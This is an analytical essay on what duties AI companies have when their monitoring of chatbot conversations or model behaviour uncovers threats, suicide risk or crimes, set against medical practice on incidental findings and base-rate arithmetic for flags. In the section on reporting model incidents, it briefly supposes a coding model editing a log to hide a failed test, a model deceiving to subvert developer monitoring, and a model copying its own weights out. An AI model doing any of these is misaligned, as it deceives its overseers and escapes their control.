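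Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because users could lose a lot when a company discloses their chatbot conversations, even if the law protects those conversations poorly. Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts may have chosen it because no person was listening. Step 2 is also open to challenge, because a therapist takes on a patient's care and a chatbot company usually doesn't promise to do so. A court might decide that the company resembles the campus police more than the doctors.

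One of several objections Lior discusses is that trained therapists predict violence poorly, and the reviewers at an AI company may have no clinical training. In Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez adds that current models cannot reliably separate hypothetical talk from real intent, so a low threshold could catch a novelist working on a murder plot. This objection applies mainly to a "should determine" standard. Courts can judge a therapist against the ordinary competence of other therapists, but content reviewers have no comparable professional standard. A duty that began only when a reviewer had actually concluded that a threat was serious would avoid much of the problem.

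Many threats that users make to a chatbot name no target. Under the rule in *Thompson*, a message about shooting "people at a mall" would probably create no duty to warn, because there is no particular person to warn. That rule makes sense if the only remedy is to call the victim, but less sense for a company that can close the account or call the police without knowing the victim's name.

Scale is another difficulty, because a chatbot company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than a therapist has patients. Lior expects a substantial number of false positives. A broad duty could also lead companies to carry out surveillance for the government and might in some situations violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the state. The amendment does not normally cover searches that a company chooses to run, but if the law compels a search,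 a court may treat it as the government's own. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in the Al Jazeera article, calls forced surveillance "probably a bridge too far" but accepts that the risk of mass killings is hard to dismiss.

Lior's narrow duty mostly avoids these objections because it applies where the company has already run the search and read the result. But it is still only a proposal. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports that no court had applied a duty to warn to an AI company when British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting.

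### What the Stored Communications Act permits

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) is a 1986 US federal law that protects the privacy of messages held by service providers. It generally forbids a provider of communication services to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of messages to anyone, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. Two exceptions matter for incidental findings, and both appear in the copy on the legal reference site FindLaw.

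The emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith, even mistakenly, that someone could die or be seriously injured and that disclosure cannot wait. The danger may be "to any person", which includes the user, so the exception covers a suicide plan for tonight as well as a planned shooting. It would not let a company send the conversation to the user's mother, because she is not a governmental entity. An alert that leaves out the conversation, like the ones OpenAI sends to parents, is easier to defend.

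The other exception lets a provider give messages to a law enforcement agency if the provider "inadvertently obtained" them and they appear to concern a crime. This is the closest American law comes to a rule for incidental findings. It does not require urgency or physical danger, so it could cover embezzlement that a reviewer comes across while checking a malware flag.

The word "inadvertently" makes the exception harder to use as monitoring becomes more deliberate. A reviewer who opens a conversation to look for malware and finds signs of fraud has a good claim to have found them by accident. That claim is weaker if such reviews turn up fraud every week, and very weak if the company has told its reviewers to look for it. In the Bioethics Commission's terms, the exception fits an incidental finding, fits an anticipatable one less well, and hardly fits a secondary one.

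It may also fail to cover plans. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats assume the threat was communicated to another person, or that another person could view it. This leaves open whether words typed only to a chatbot would qualify. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, so for a suicide plan the company would normally have to rely on the emergency exception.

Neither exception requires a company to disclose anything. Under the SCA, a provider "may" disclose, which protects a company that does so from liability under the Act but gives a victim's family no right to sue one that stays silent. By contrast, federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it.

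The Stored Communications Act (SCA) may not apply to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store data for customers. In a chatbot conversation, the company's software receives the user's message, so a court might treat the company as the intended recipient. The Act's general ban on disclosing message contents would then have almost no effect, because an exception permits disclosure with the recipient's consent. The Act separately protects data held by remote storage and processing services, but only if the provider may access the contents solely to provide those services. A company that also reads conversations to enforce its rules may not qualify.

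Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies and use it only as a benchmark, alongside health privacy law and California's rules for therapists. For disclosure, all three require serious harm, some form of urgency, and a judgment based on facts or made in good faith. Only the California rules require an identifiable or foreseeable victim. If the SCA does not apply, companies have more freedom to disclose than its exceptions give them, subject to state privacy law and their own promises to users.

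### Europe's duty to report suspected crimes

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than US law by making some referrals compulsory. Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service that becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it must notify the authorities in the state where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

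Article 18 requires only that the provider suspect a crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, whereas the SCA's emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that disclosure cannot wait. A credible plan for a shooting next year could therefore trigger Article 18, but a suicide plan normally would not, because the article covers only criminal offences.

Two other articles cover the period before the operator becomes aware of a problem. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Article 7 deals with voluntary searches. EU law normally protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content as long as it does not know about the content, and some providers feared they would lose this protection if they searched for such content. Under Article 7, they do not lose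 it merely because they search carefully and in good faith.

Article 7 protects a provider that searches for illegal content, but once the provider finds such content, it must act quickly to remove it or lose the protection for that content. Article 18 also applies if the content suggests a threat to life.

It is uncertain whether these requirements apply to chatbots, because the Act does not mention them. The Act defines hosting as storing information provided by users at their request. Chatbot companies appear to do this when they save users' messages and uploaded files for them to return to later. The argument for including chatbots is stronger where a company hosts custom chatbots that users have built and published.

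On the other hand, a chatbot's purpose is to generate answers, and storing the conversation may be only a side effect. The model's replies are also not information that a user provided, so the liability protection, and with it Article 7, is hard to apply to them. For Article 18, though, the user's words matter most. The better reading is that a provider hosts those words when it keeps a chat history for the user, and must report a threat that a reviewer finds in it. The argument is much weaker for a temporary chat that disappears when the user closes it.

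ChatGPT also has a search function, and the Act imposes extra duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a duty to assess the risks they create. But Article 18 applies to hosting services, so classifying ChatGPT as a very large search engine would not by itself settle whether OpenAI must report a threat in a private chat.

### Canada's disclosure bill

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to publish the circumstances in which they would call the police, but it would not require them to call.

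The bill, as published on the Parliament of Canada's website, would require each large chatbot service to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances of each notification. The company must publish the plan but leave out those circumstances. The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by stating that it has none.

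The bill is stricter about what happens inside the chat. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a person. Under the penalties listed in Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a company that broke these rules could have to pay up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

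The law firm Osler notes that the bill would not require operators to search proactively for harmful content. But in practice the crisis rule would require a kind of search, since a service cannot interrupt a suicidal user without software that checks what every user writes. That software could detect a planned shooting as easily as a suicide plan, and the company would then know of a danger it had no statutory duty to report.

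British Columbia objects to this gap. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called the bill a promising step that "does fall short" of the province's request for a national reporting threshold for credible threats of violence. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the federal culture minister, Marc Miller, told the province's attorney general that the government wants guidelines on what platforms should report. Regulations might also add a reporting duty later, because the bill lets the government prescribe further measures for users who express an intention to harm themselves or others. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that by September the attorney general was also asking for a change to the Criminal Code.

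Other critics think the bill already encourages too much reporting. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will take the disclosure rule as a hint to pass on sensitive chats, giving police conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The government's own legal review, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

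Both objections have some merit, but British Columbia's is more direct. A company could satisfy the law by publishing a threshold so high that it never called the police. Publication would still have some effect, because a company that ignored its own criteria would struggle to explain why to a court. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also warns that the plans could become a roadmap for class actions.

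None of this is law yet. After debate in October, the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of public testimony left as of 5 December and would turn to amendments in the new year. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who said the government itself estimated it would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the new regulator and have rules or guidance in place.

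### California's crisis protocols

California already has a narrower version of Canada's crisis rule. SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. It might cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since the test is what the system can do and many people use such assistants for company.

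An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish the protocol and, from 1 July 2027, report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made, without identifying any user.

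SB 243 does not require the operator to tell the police, a parent or anyone else about a particular user, and it does not cover threats against other people. A user injured by an operator's violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives the duty more force than a company's voluntary policy. In the invented case of the user who asks for a script to wipe a laptop before a suicide, the law would require a referral if the service counts as a companion chatbot and the user says enough to reveal the plan, even though the company built its classifier to find malware.

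### Reporting what the model does

When the finding concerns the model itself, the main duties fall on the companies that develop the most powerful models. These duties are mostly to tell regulators about the problem, and they apply only in narrow circumstances.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

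- theft, alteration or unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by the model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

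If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The deception trigger is the most relevant to monitoring because it is the only one that applies before anyone has suffered harm. It has a large exception for deception in tests designed to provoke it. If an agent monitor catches a coding model editing a log to hide a failed test from its developer, the exception does not apply, because the model deceived the developer during ordinary work. But the developer would have to report the episode only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgment first. Most discoveries of minor deception will therefore create no duty under SB 53.

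The duty to report also falls on the developer, not its customers. An employer that notices the same behaviour in an agent it uses does not have to tell California, although members of the public can also report incidents to the state. SB 53 separately protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report certain serious dangers to the authorities, so a reviewer whose company decides not to report may have some protection in going to the state.

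Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm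 to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, even if it has not proved that the model was the cause. A model copying its own weights out of the company's systems counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

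The European definition would not cover the edited log, because it caused no harm. It could cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers, even if the agent had deceived nobody. California's law would cover the hospital case only if it fit one of the law's four categories, for example if the developer had lost control of the model and a patient died.

### Duties and permissions compared

| Finding | Jurisdiction | Duty or permission | Trigger | Recipient |
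|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's threat of violence | California, therapists only | Duty | The patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police |
| Danger of death or serious injury, including suicide | US, if the SCA applies | Permission | A good-faith belief that an emergency requires disclosure without delay | A governmental entity |
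| Apparent evidence of a crime | US, if the SCA applies | Permission | The provider obtained the messages inadvertently | A law enforcement agency |
| Child sexual abuse material | US | Duty | Actual knowledge | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children |
| A suspected crime threatening life or safety | EU, if the service counts as hosting | Duty | The provider becomes aware of information that gives rise to suspicion | Police or judicial authorities, or Europol in some cases |
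| Suicidal thoughts | California, companion chatbots | Duty to refer the user to a crisis service | The user expresses them | The user |
| Suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone | Canada, under Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Duty to interrupt the chat and offer human help, with no duty to tell the police | The user expresses them | The user |
| A critical safety incident, including some deception by a model | California | Duty | Discovery, with 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
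| A critical safety incident | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Duty | A determination that it occurred, with 72 hours to report | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | EU | Duty | Serious harm linked to the model, with a report due without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

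## What medicine learned from incidental findings

Hospitals and researchers have followed up many thousands of incidental findings to see which ones mattered. They have tried several rules for handling these findings and reversed at least one after an outcry. Their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when people act on incidental findings, although body scans differ from conversations in ways that limit the comparison.

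### How often scans show something unexpected

O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, pooled 20 systematic reviews that covered 240 studies and about 627,000 patients. The share of patients with an incidental finding depended heavily on the type of scan: 45% for chest CT, 38% for colon CT, 34% for heart MRI, 22% for brain or spine MRI, and only 2% for whole-body PET. It also depended on what doctors counted. In chest CT studies that counted only unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, the share was 2%.

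The danger varied just as much from organ to organ.

| Organ | Share of incidental findings that were malignant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon* | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate* | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland)* | 5% | 2–10% |
| Adrenal gland | Almost 0% | 0–0.5% |
| Brain | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

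*These figures include patients who already had cancer.

A doctor can therefore reassure most patients with a lump on the adrenal gland but should quickly investigate one in the breast. Official advice has not always matched these risks. For adrenal lumps that did not need surgery, a 2009 American guideline recommended another scan after three to six months, and then yearly scans for one or two years.

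In 15 of the 20 analyses behind these averages, the results varied from study to study by much more than chance would explain, partly because radiologists have no agreed definition of a finding worth reporting. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* counted only findings that might threaten life or seriously affect health, and its rate for brain scans was about a tenth of the 22% that O'Sullivan and colleagues reported.

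The umbrella review also cannot show whether patients benefited, which O'Sullivan and colleagues say would take randomised trials. Davenport (2023), in *Incidental findings and low value care*, argues that most incidental findings do not improve health and that several biases make them look more useful than they are. Early detection lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if the patient dies on the same day they would have otherwise. Scans also catch slow-growing tumours more often than fast-growing ones, because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer. Some of those tumours would never have caused harm, so treating them raises survival figures without helping the patients.

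### Two ways of reading the same scans

The UK Biobank study that Nix and Graham and colleagues cite did follow people up. UK Biobank is a research project with half a million British volunteers. Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018) wrote to everyone with a potentially serious finding and to their family doctors, and collected the final diagnoses over about six months (*Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*).

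The study used scans from the same 1,000 volunteers to compare a full review by radiologists with the radiographers' method, in which a radiologist checked only the scans that radiographers had flagged. The full review produced more flags, and the results by scan type show where the extra ones came from.

| Scan | Full review: people flagged | Full review: seriously ill | Radiographers' flags, after a radiologist's check | Radiographers' method: seriously ill |
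|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | 67 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Brain MRI | 18 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Body MRI | 68 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Bone-density X-ray | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| More than one scan | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 18 | 5 |

Skipping the full review of body scans would have spared up to 65 people a false alarm and missed three serious illnesses. Skipping it for heart scans would have spared up to 54 people but missed as many as 13 illnesses, so a single rule for every kind of scan is wasteful.

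False alarms had physical as well as emotional consequences. Twelve people whose finding turned out not to be serious had an invasive procedure or an operation, compared with 11 of the seriously ill. Even a correct finding could be hard to bear, and one seriously ill participant wrote, "I feel as if I was mugged by medical technology." Family doctors thought that 51 of the 86 patients they assessed had benefited overall and that 35 had suffered net harm.

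Gibson (2018), in *Potentially serious incidental findings in the UK Biobank Imaging Study*, compared the hospital costs of the 179 people with those of 179 similar volunteers who had no such finding. The two groups' costs did not differ significantly in the year before the letters went out. In the year after, the first group's care cost £431,114 and the second group's £147,817. Of the first group's total, £239,021 (more than half) went on the 158 people who were not seriously ill, or about £1,500 each. Care for those who were seriously ill cost about £9,100 each.

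Gibson did not cost the radiographers' method separately. If hospital care for its 18 people cost as much on average as for others with the same outcome, the total would have been about £65,000, or £13,000 for each serious illness found, compared with £20,500 under full review. This estimate is very rough, because one operation can make up most of the cost for a small group. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, one participant accounted for 35,208 of the 44,988 Swiss francs spent on 15 people.

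Because both methods covered the same volunteers, the study clearly shows how much the choice of method matters. Gibson then added 6,334 people whose scans only the radiographers had screened, and found that the method affected the number of findings more than age, smoking, weight or anything else she examined. But the study cannot show what the radiologists missed, because nobody checked the other 821 people for undetected disease. Full review appears to have missed no serious illness only because the study used it as the standard. The study also doesn't show whether early diagnosis helped the 21 people who were seriously ill. The cost figures, which cover all hospital care but leave out visits to family doctors, measure how much extra care people used, not whether it helped them.

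UK Biobank kept the radiographers' method for its planned 100,000 scans, as *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* explains. Gibson and colleagues projected that this would mean about 1,300 false alarms instead of 15,800, and 500 serious diagnoses instead of 2,100. They argue that a missed illness leaves a volunteer no worse off than before the scan, whereas a false alarm does harm. That is a reasonable defence as long as volunteers do not assume that hearing nothing means they are healthy, since someone who ignores chest pain on that assumption is worse off for having been scanned.

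### Planning ahead and telling people first

The defence also depends on what volunteers knew when they agreed to the scan, and medical guidance has concentrated on this. In 2008 the law professor Susan Wolf and colleagues recommended that researchers plan for incidental findings before a study starts and explain the plan in the consent form. Researchers should disclose a finding that offers the participant a strong net benefit, unless the participant has chosen not to know. They may disclose one with a possible benefit and should not disclose one that is unlikely to help. They generally have no duty to look for such findings.

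In 2013 the Bioethics Commission extended similar advice to clinics and to companies that sell tests directly to consumers. Before a test, practitioners should describe the findings it is likely to produce and say which ones they will and will not report. Professional bodies should draw up lists of these findings for each kind of test, so that doctors do not have to improvise. The Commission added that patients need access to a health system that can deal with whatever the tests reveal.

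UK Biobank followed this approach, explaining in its consent materials that it would tell volunteers and their doctors about any potentially serious finding. But two days after the scan, 26% of the 607 people who answered a questionnaire wrongly believed they could choose whether to be told. In interviews, some people could not recall the details but were not worried, because they trusted UK Biobank to act properly. They had not fully understood what a finding would mean for them until they received one. UK Biobank has since made its materials clearer, but advance notice seems more likely to produce general trust than informed agreement to particular disclosures.

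### The genetics list

A laboratory that sequences a patient's genome for one reason can use the same data to check for many other problems at little extra cost. In March 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommended that laboratories always run such a check on at least 56 genes. Under this recommendation, patients could avoid the extra search only by refusing the sequencing altogether.

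A gene gets on the list only if its harmful variants greatly raise the risk of a serious disease and doctors can do something about it. *BRCA1* qualifies because women with a harmful variant can have extra cancer screening or preventive surgery. The list excludes genes for untreatable diseases, however severe. Laboratories also leave out variants whose effects are uncertain.

In a newspaper article on the Commission's report, Wolf objected that findings now considered incidental could later become secondary findings. She wrote that if she sees her doctor about a pain in her foot, the doctor investigates the foot and does not look for 56 other possible problems. Patients may refuse even life-saving treatment, so they can surely refuse an extra test. The Commission had said that doctors could either respect such a refusal or turn the patient away, and Wolf thought this gave doctors too much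 power.

The Commission had good reason to welcome the change from incidental to secondary findings, since doctors can explain a planned search in advance much better than an accidental finding. But the explanation is of little use to patients who must accept the search to get the test they need. The ACMG came to agree in April 2014 and advised that patients should be able to decline the extra analysis and still have the sequencing.

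The list has kept growing, as Wolf feared. It had 78 genes in 2022 (Schaare, Ward and Boccuto, *Incidental Findings in Study Participants*, 2022), and the 2025 version has 84, 50% more than the original. The list is voluntary and applies to doctors treating patients. Schaare and colleagues want researchers to follow it too, but American laboratories face conflicting rules. Federal privacy law gives people a right to see their health information, but the agency that certifies laboratories tells uncertified ones, including many research laboratories, not to release individual results. The agency is concerned about accuracy, because research laboratories do not have to check results to the standard required for treatment.

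### What patients and research participants want

*A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* (Ewuoso, 2016) covered 19 studies of patients, the public, researchers and ethics boards. In 17 of them, a majority favoured telling participants about incidental findings. Support was strongest for findings that were accurate, serious and treatable. In two of the studies, some professionals wanted to report serious, preventable conditions even to people who had asked not to know.

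People who want their scan results don't always act on them. *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* describes a research centre where 87% of participants wanted their results whether or not they mattered medically. But only 63% of those the centre encouraged to see a doctor did so. The reasons the others gave included not being able to afford it (29%) and already knowing about the problem (14%).

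UK Biobank surveyed people who had received a finding, which is more informative than asking about a hypothetical one. Of 145 people, 142 were glad to know. Yet only 37% thought that researchers should always tell participants, compared with 65% of family doctors. Of the 105 people who answered this question twice, 36 changed their answer. Gratitude is weak evidence that telling people was right, because someone who has spent weeks fearing cancer may feel grateful to learn that the lump is harmless.

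All 19 studies in Ewuoso's review came from the United States or Canada. Ewuoso points out that in Nigeria, a person can lose their inheritance and their place in the community because of a finding of misattributed paternity, and that many Nigerians would therefore not want researchers to disclose it. Companies with users worldwide should be careful about applying North American preferences to everyone.

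### Findings from phones and wearables

A scan records a single moment, but a phone or smartwatch can collect data about its owner all day. Psychiatric researchers combine these data with brain scans and genetic tests in what they call deep phenotyping, and use machine learning to look for patterns. This is the closest medical parallel to AI monitoring, because software analyses private behaviour as it happens and may reveal an emergency.

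In *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues imagine a study of relapse among people with addictions. One participant has recently survived an opioid overdose. Two weeks after he leaves hospital, his phone shows that he is back where he overdosed, and his wearable shows that his breathing has slowed dramatically. Should the researchers call an ambulance? Another participant starts drinking again, turns up drunk at work and loses his job. He later realises that his location, messages and survey answers could have revealed the relapse, and he wishes someone had contacted him.

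Kim and colleagues identify four features that set such findings apart:

- They are specific, because the data show where and when something happened and how long it lasted. A scan may show signs of heavy drinking, but a phone can place a drunk person at work on Tuesday morning.
- They are actionable, because researchers can see the event while there is still time to respond.
- They are numerous, because every extra stream of data brings its own findings.
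- They are probabilistic, because an algorithm infers them from several indirect signs. Slow breathing could mean an overdose, deep sleep or a loose strap.

The last two features make each other worse. Suppose that an algorithm checks one data stream every hour and wrongly raises the alarm once in 1,000 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy participant sets off at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is

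1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51%.

With three such streams it rises to 88%. These figures are invented, and real errors tend to cluster in the same people, but repeated checks can turn a small error rate into many false alarms. The same is true of a classifier that scores every message from a daily chatbot user.

The usual medical criteria for disclosure do not help much here. Actionability excludes most genes from the ACMG's list, but it would exclude very little of what a phone reveals in real time. Certainty is hard to judge because the purpose of the study may be to find out how accurate the algorithm is. The law offers little guidance either. Most American duties to report apply to members of particular professions acting in their professional role. A negligence claim would probably depend on what competent researchers normally do, and the field has no consensus on that. The duty of easy rescue is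 clearer in the overdose case, provided that somebody is watching the data, because calling an ambulance takes a minute and the man may be dying.

Suicide researchers have come closest to agreeing on a standard. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Nock and colleagues published a consensus statement on the digital monitoring of people at risk of suicide. Its 24 experts included scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience of suicide risk. Over several rounds of surveys and discussion, they agreed on who should be able to take part in studies, what the consent process should cover, how staff should review data during a study, and how they should respond to different levels of risk in real time.

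Researchers who follow this approach have to decide, before they collect any data, how they will respond to it. If a study asks about suicidal thoughts every evening but staff read the answers once a week, staff can't help on the night someone reports a plan. Participants need to know that, or they may assume someone is reading their answers each night.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

In the UK Biobank results, the number of findings depended mainly on who read the scans and how. An AI company makes the same kind of choice when it sets a threshold or tells reviewers how much of a conversation to read. It can predict the effect of that choice, so it should not treat what it finds or misses as mere luck. It can also set different rules for different findings, as the contrast between heart and body scans suggests. For example, a company might have staff check every flag for a planned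 shooting but let the chatbot respond automatically to milder signs of distress.

AI companies should also measure outcomes, though this is harder for them than for UK Biobank, which knew its volunteers' names and could write to their doctors. A chatbot company may never learn whether a user it referred to the police was dangerous or whether a crisis number helped. If it counts every alert as a life saved, it makes the mistake Davenport describes, because many of those users would have been safe anyway. The company could ask some users a few weeks later whether the response helped, but those who most needed help may be the least likely to answer.

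A published list of findings and responses would be useful too, but it could not be applied as mechanically as the ACMG's. A harmful *BRCA1* variant means much the same thing in any laboratory report, whereas "I'm going to kill him" may come from a novelist, an angry brother or someone with a gun. A list for conversations therefore has to describe situations and leave room for judgment.

Medicine's rules on consent are the hardest to apply to AI monitoring. A patient can refuse a genetic result because the risk is mostly the patient's own, although relatives may share it. A user who threatens someone else cannot reasonably opt out of the company's response, because the risk falls on the victim. The case for letting users opt out is stronger when they endanger only themselves, but a person in a crisis may not want what they wanted when they signed up. Like patients under the ACMG's 2013 recommendations,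 many users must currently accept the monitoring or go without the service. Advance notice can also lead users to stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to a less careful one, whereas telling patients that a radiologist will read their scan does not change what the scan shows.

UK Biobank could hand each finding to a family doctor who already knew the patient and had weeks to decide what to do, but a chatbot company can usually turn only to the police or a crisis line. Even when researchers urged research volunteers to see a doctor, 37% did not, so a company cannot assume that displaying a phone number has dealt with the problem.

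Little of medicine's guidance on consent applies when the finding concerns the model. If an agent monitor reveals that a coding model hid a failed test, engineers can investigate without needing a patient's consent or making a patient anxious. The evidence on false alarms still matters, because engineers who spend time on harmless oddities have less time for serious problems.

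## How often a monitor's flag is right

In UK Biobank, about one volunteer in 50 was seriously ill, and radiographers were right about only 5 of the 66 people they flagged. Emergencies are far rarer in chatbot conversations, so a monitor has to be much more accurate than the radiographers for the same share of its flags to be right.

### The base rate

Three numbers determine how many flags are correct:

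- sensitivity (s), the share of real cases that the monitor flags;
- specificity (t), the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone;
- prevalence (p), the share of all cases that are real.

The share of flags that are correct, or positive predictive value (PPV), is then

PPV = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

In an invented example, a company runs a classifier over one million conversations, 100 of which involve a real emergency. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. It flags 90 of the emergencies, but it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of its flags are right, because harmless conversations outnumber emergencies by almost 10,000 to one.

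Now suppose that a person reads every flagged conversation, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| Stage | Emergencies found | False alarms | Emergencies missed in total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's flag | 90 | About 5,000 | 10 | 1.8% |
| After human review | 81 | About 250 | 19 | 24% |

Review is probably less accurate than this in practice, because the harmless conversations that reach a reviewer are the ones that look most like emergencies. Without review, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half its flags to be right.

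If a duty to act began with the flag, the company would have to act on about 57 people for each emergency it found. That is tolerable if acting means giving someone a crisis number, but not if it means sending the police. Under the harms assumed earlier, a police visit makes sense only when more than about 9% of flags are correct. The classifier's flags fall far short of that threshold, but flags that have been reviewed exceed it.

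If the duty began with the review, it would involve about four people for each emergency, but nine more emergencies would be missed. It would also fit the legal standard of actual knowledge. But the company could then postpone the duty by leaving flags unread, and it would have a reason to, since reading all 5,090 flags at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours. Under a sensible rule, a flag would trigger an automatic message and a prompt review, and only the review could trigger a referral.

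Repeated flags on one user are better evidence than a single flag. In this example, each independent flag multiplies the odds of an emergency by s / (1 − t), or 180, so one flag raises the probability from 0.01% to 1.8% and a second would raise it to 76%. But flags on the same user are rarely independent. A crime novelist, for example, may set off the classifier every evening. The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* alleges 38 flags. These would be stronger evidence than one flag, but how much stronger depends on what set them off.

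### Tests of crisis detection

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter that the health-technology company Verily built to detect mental-health crises. The filter is a language model instructed to recognise a crisis and classify it by type, such as suicide, psychosis, neglect or violence towards others. Real crisis messages are hard to obtain because they are sensitive, so the researchers had language models write 1,800 messages, many with slang and spelling mistakes. Half were crises and half were ordinary health messages about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. Two clinicians labelled all of them. The researchers also tested the filter on 794 messages about mental health from a public NVIDIA dataset, after clinicians changed any labels they disagreed with.

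On Verily's own messages, the filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On NVIDIA's messages, sensitivity was similar, at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The harmless messages in Verily's set were probably easier to classify, because a question about insurance is easy to distinguish from a suicide threat.

Half the messages in each set were crises, far more than in normal use, so Nelson and colleagues projected what share of flags would be correct if crises were rarer.

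| Share of messages that are crises | Flags correct, at the error rates on Verily's messages | Flags correct, at the error rates on NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |

If one message in 10,000 involves a crisis, the formula gives about 1.2% and 0.07%. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to run without human review.

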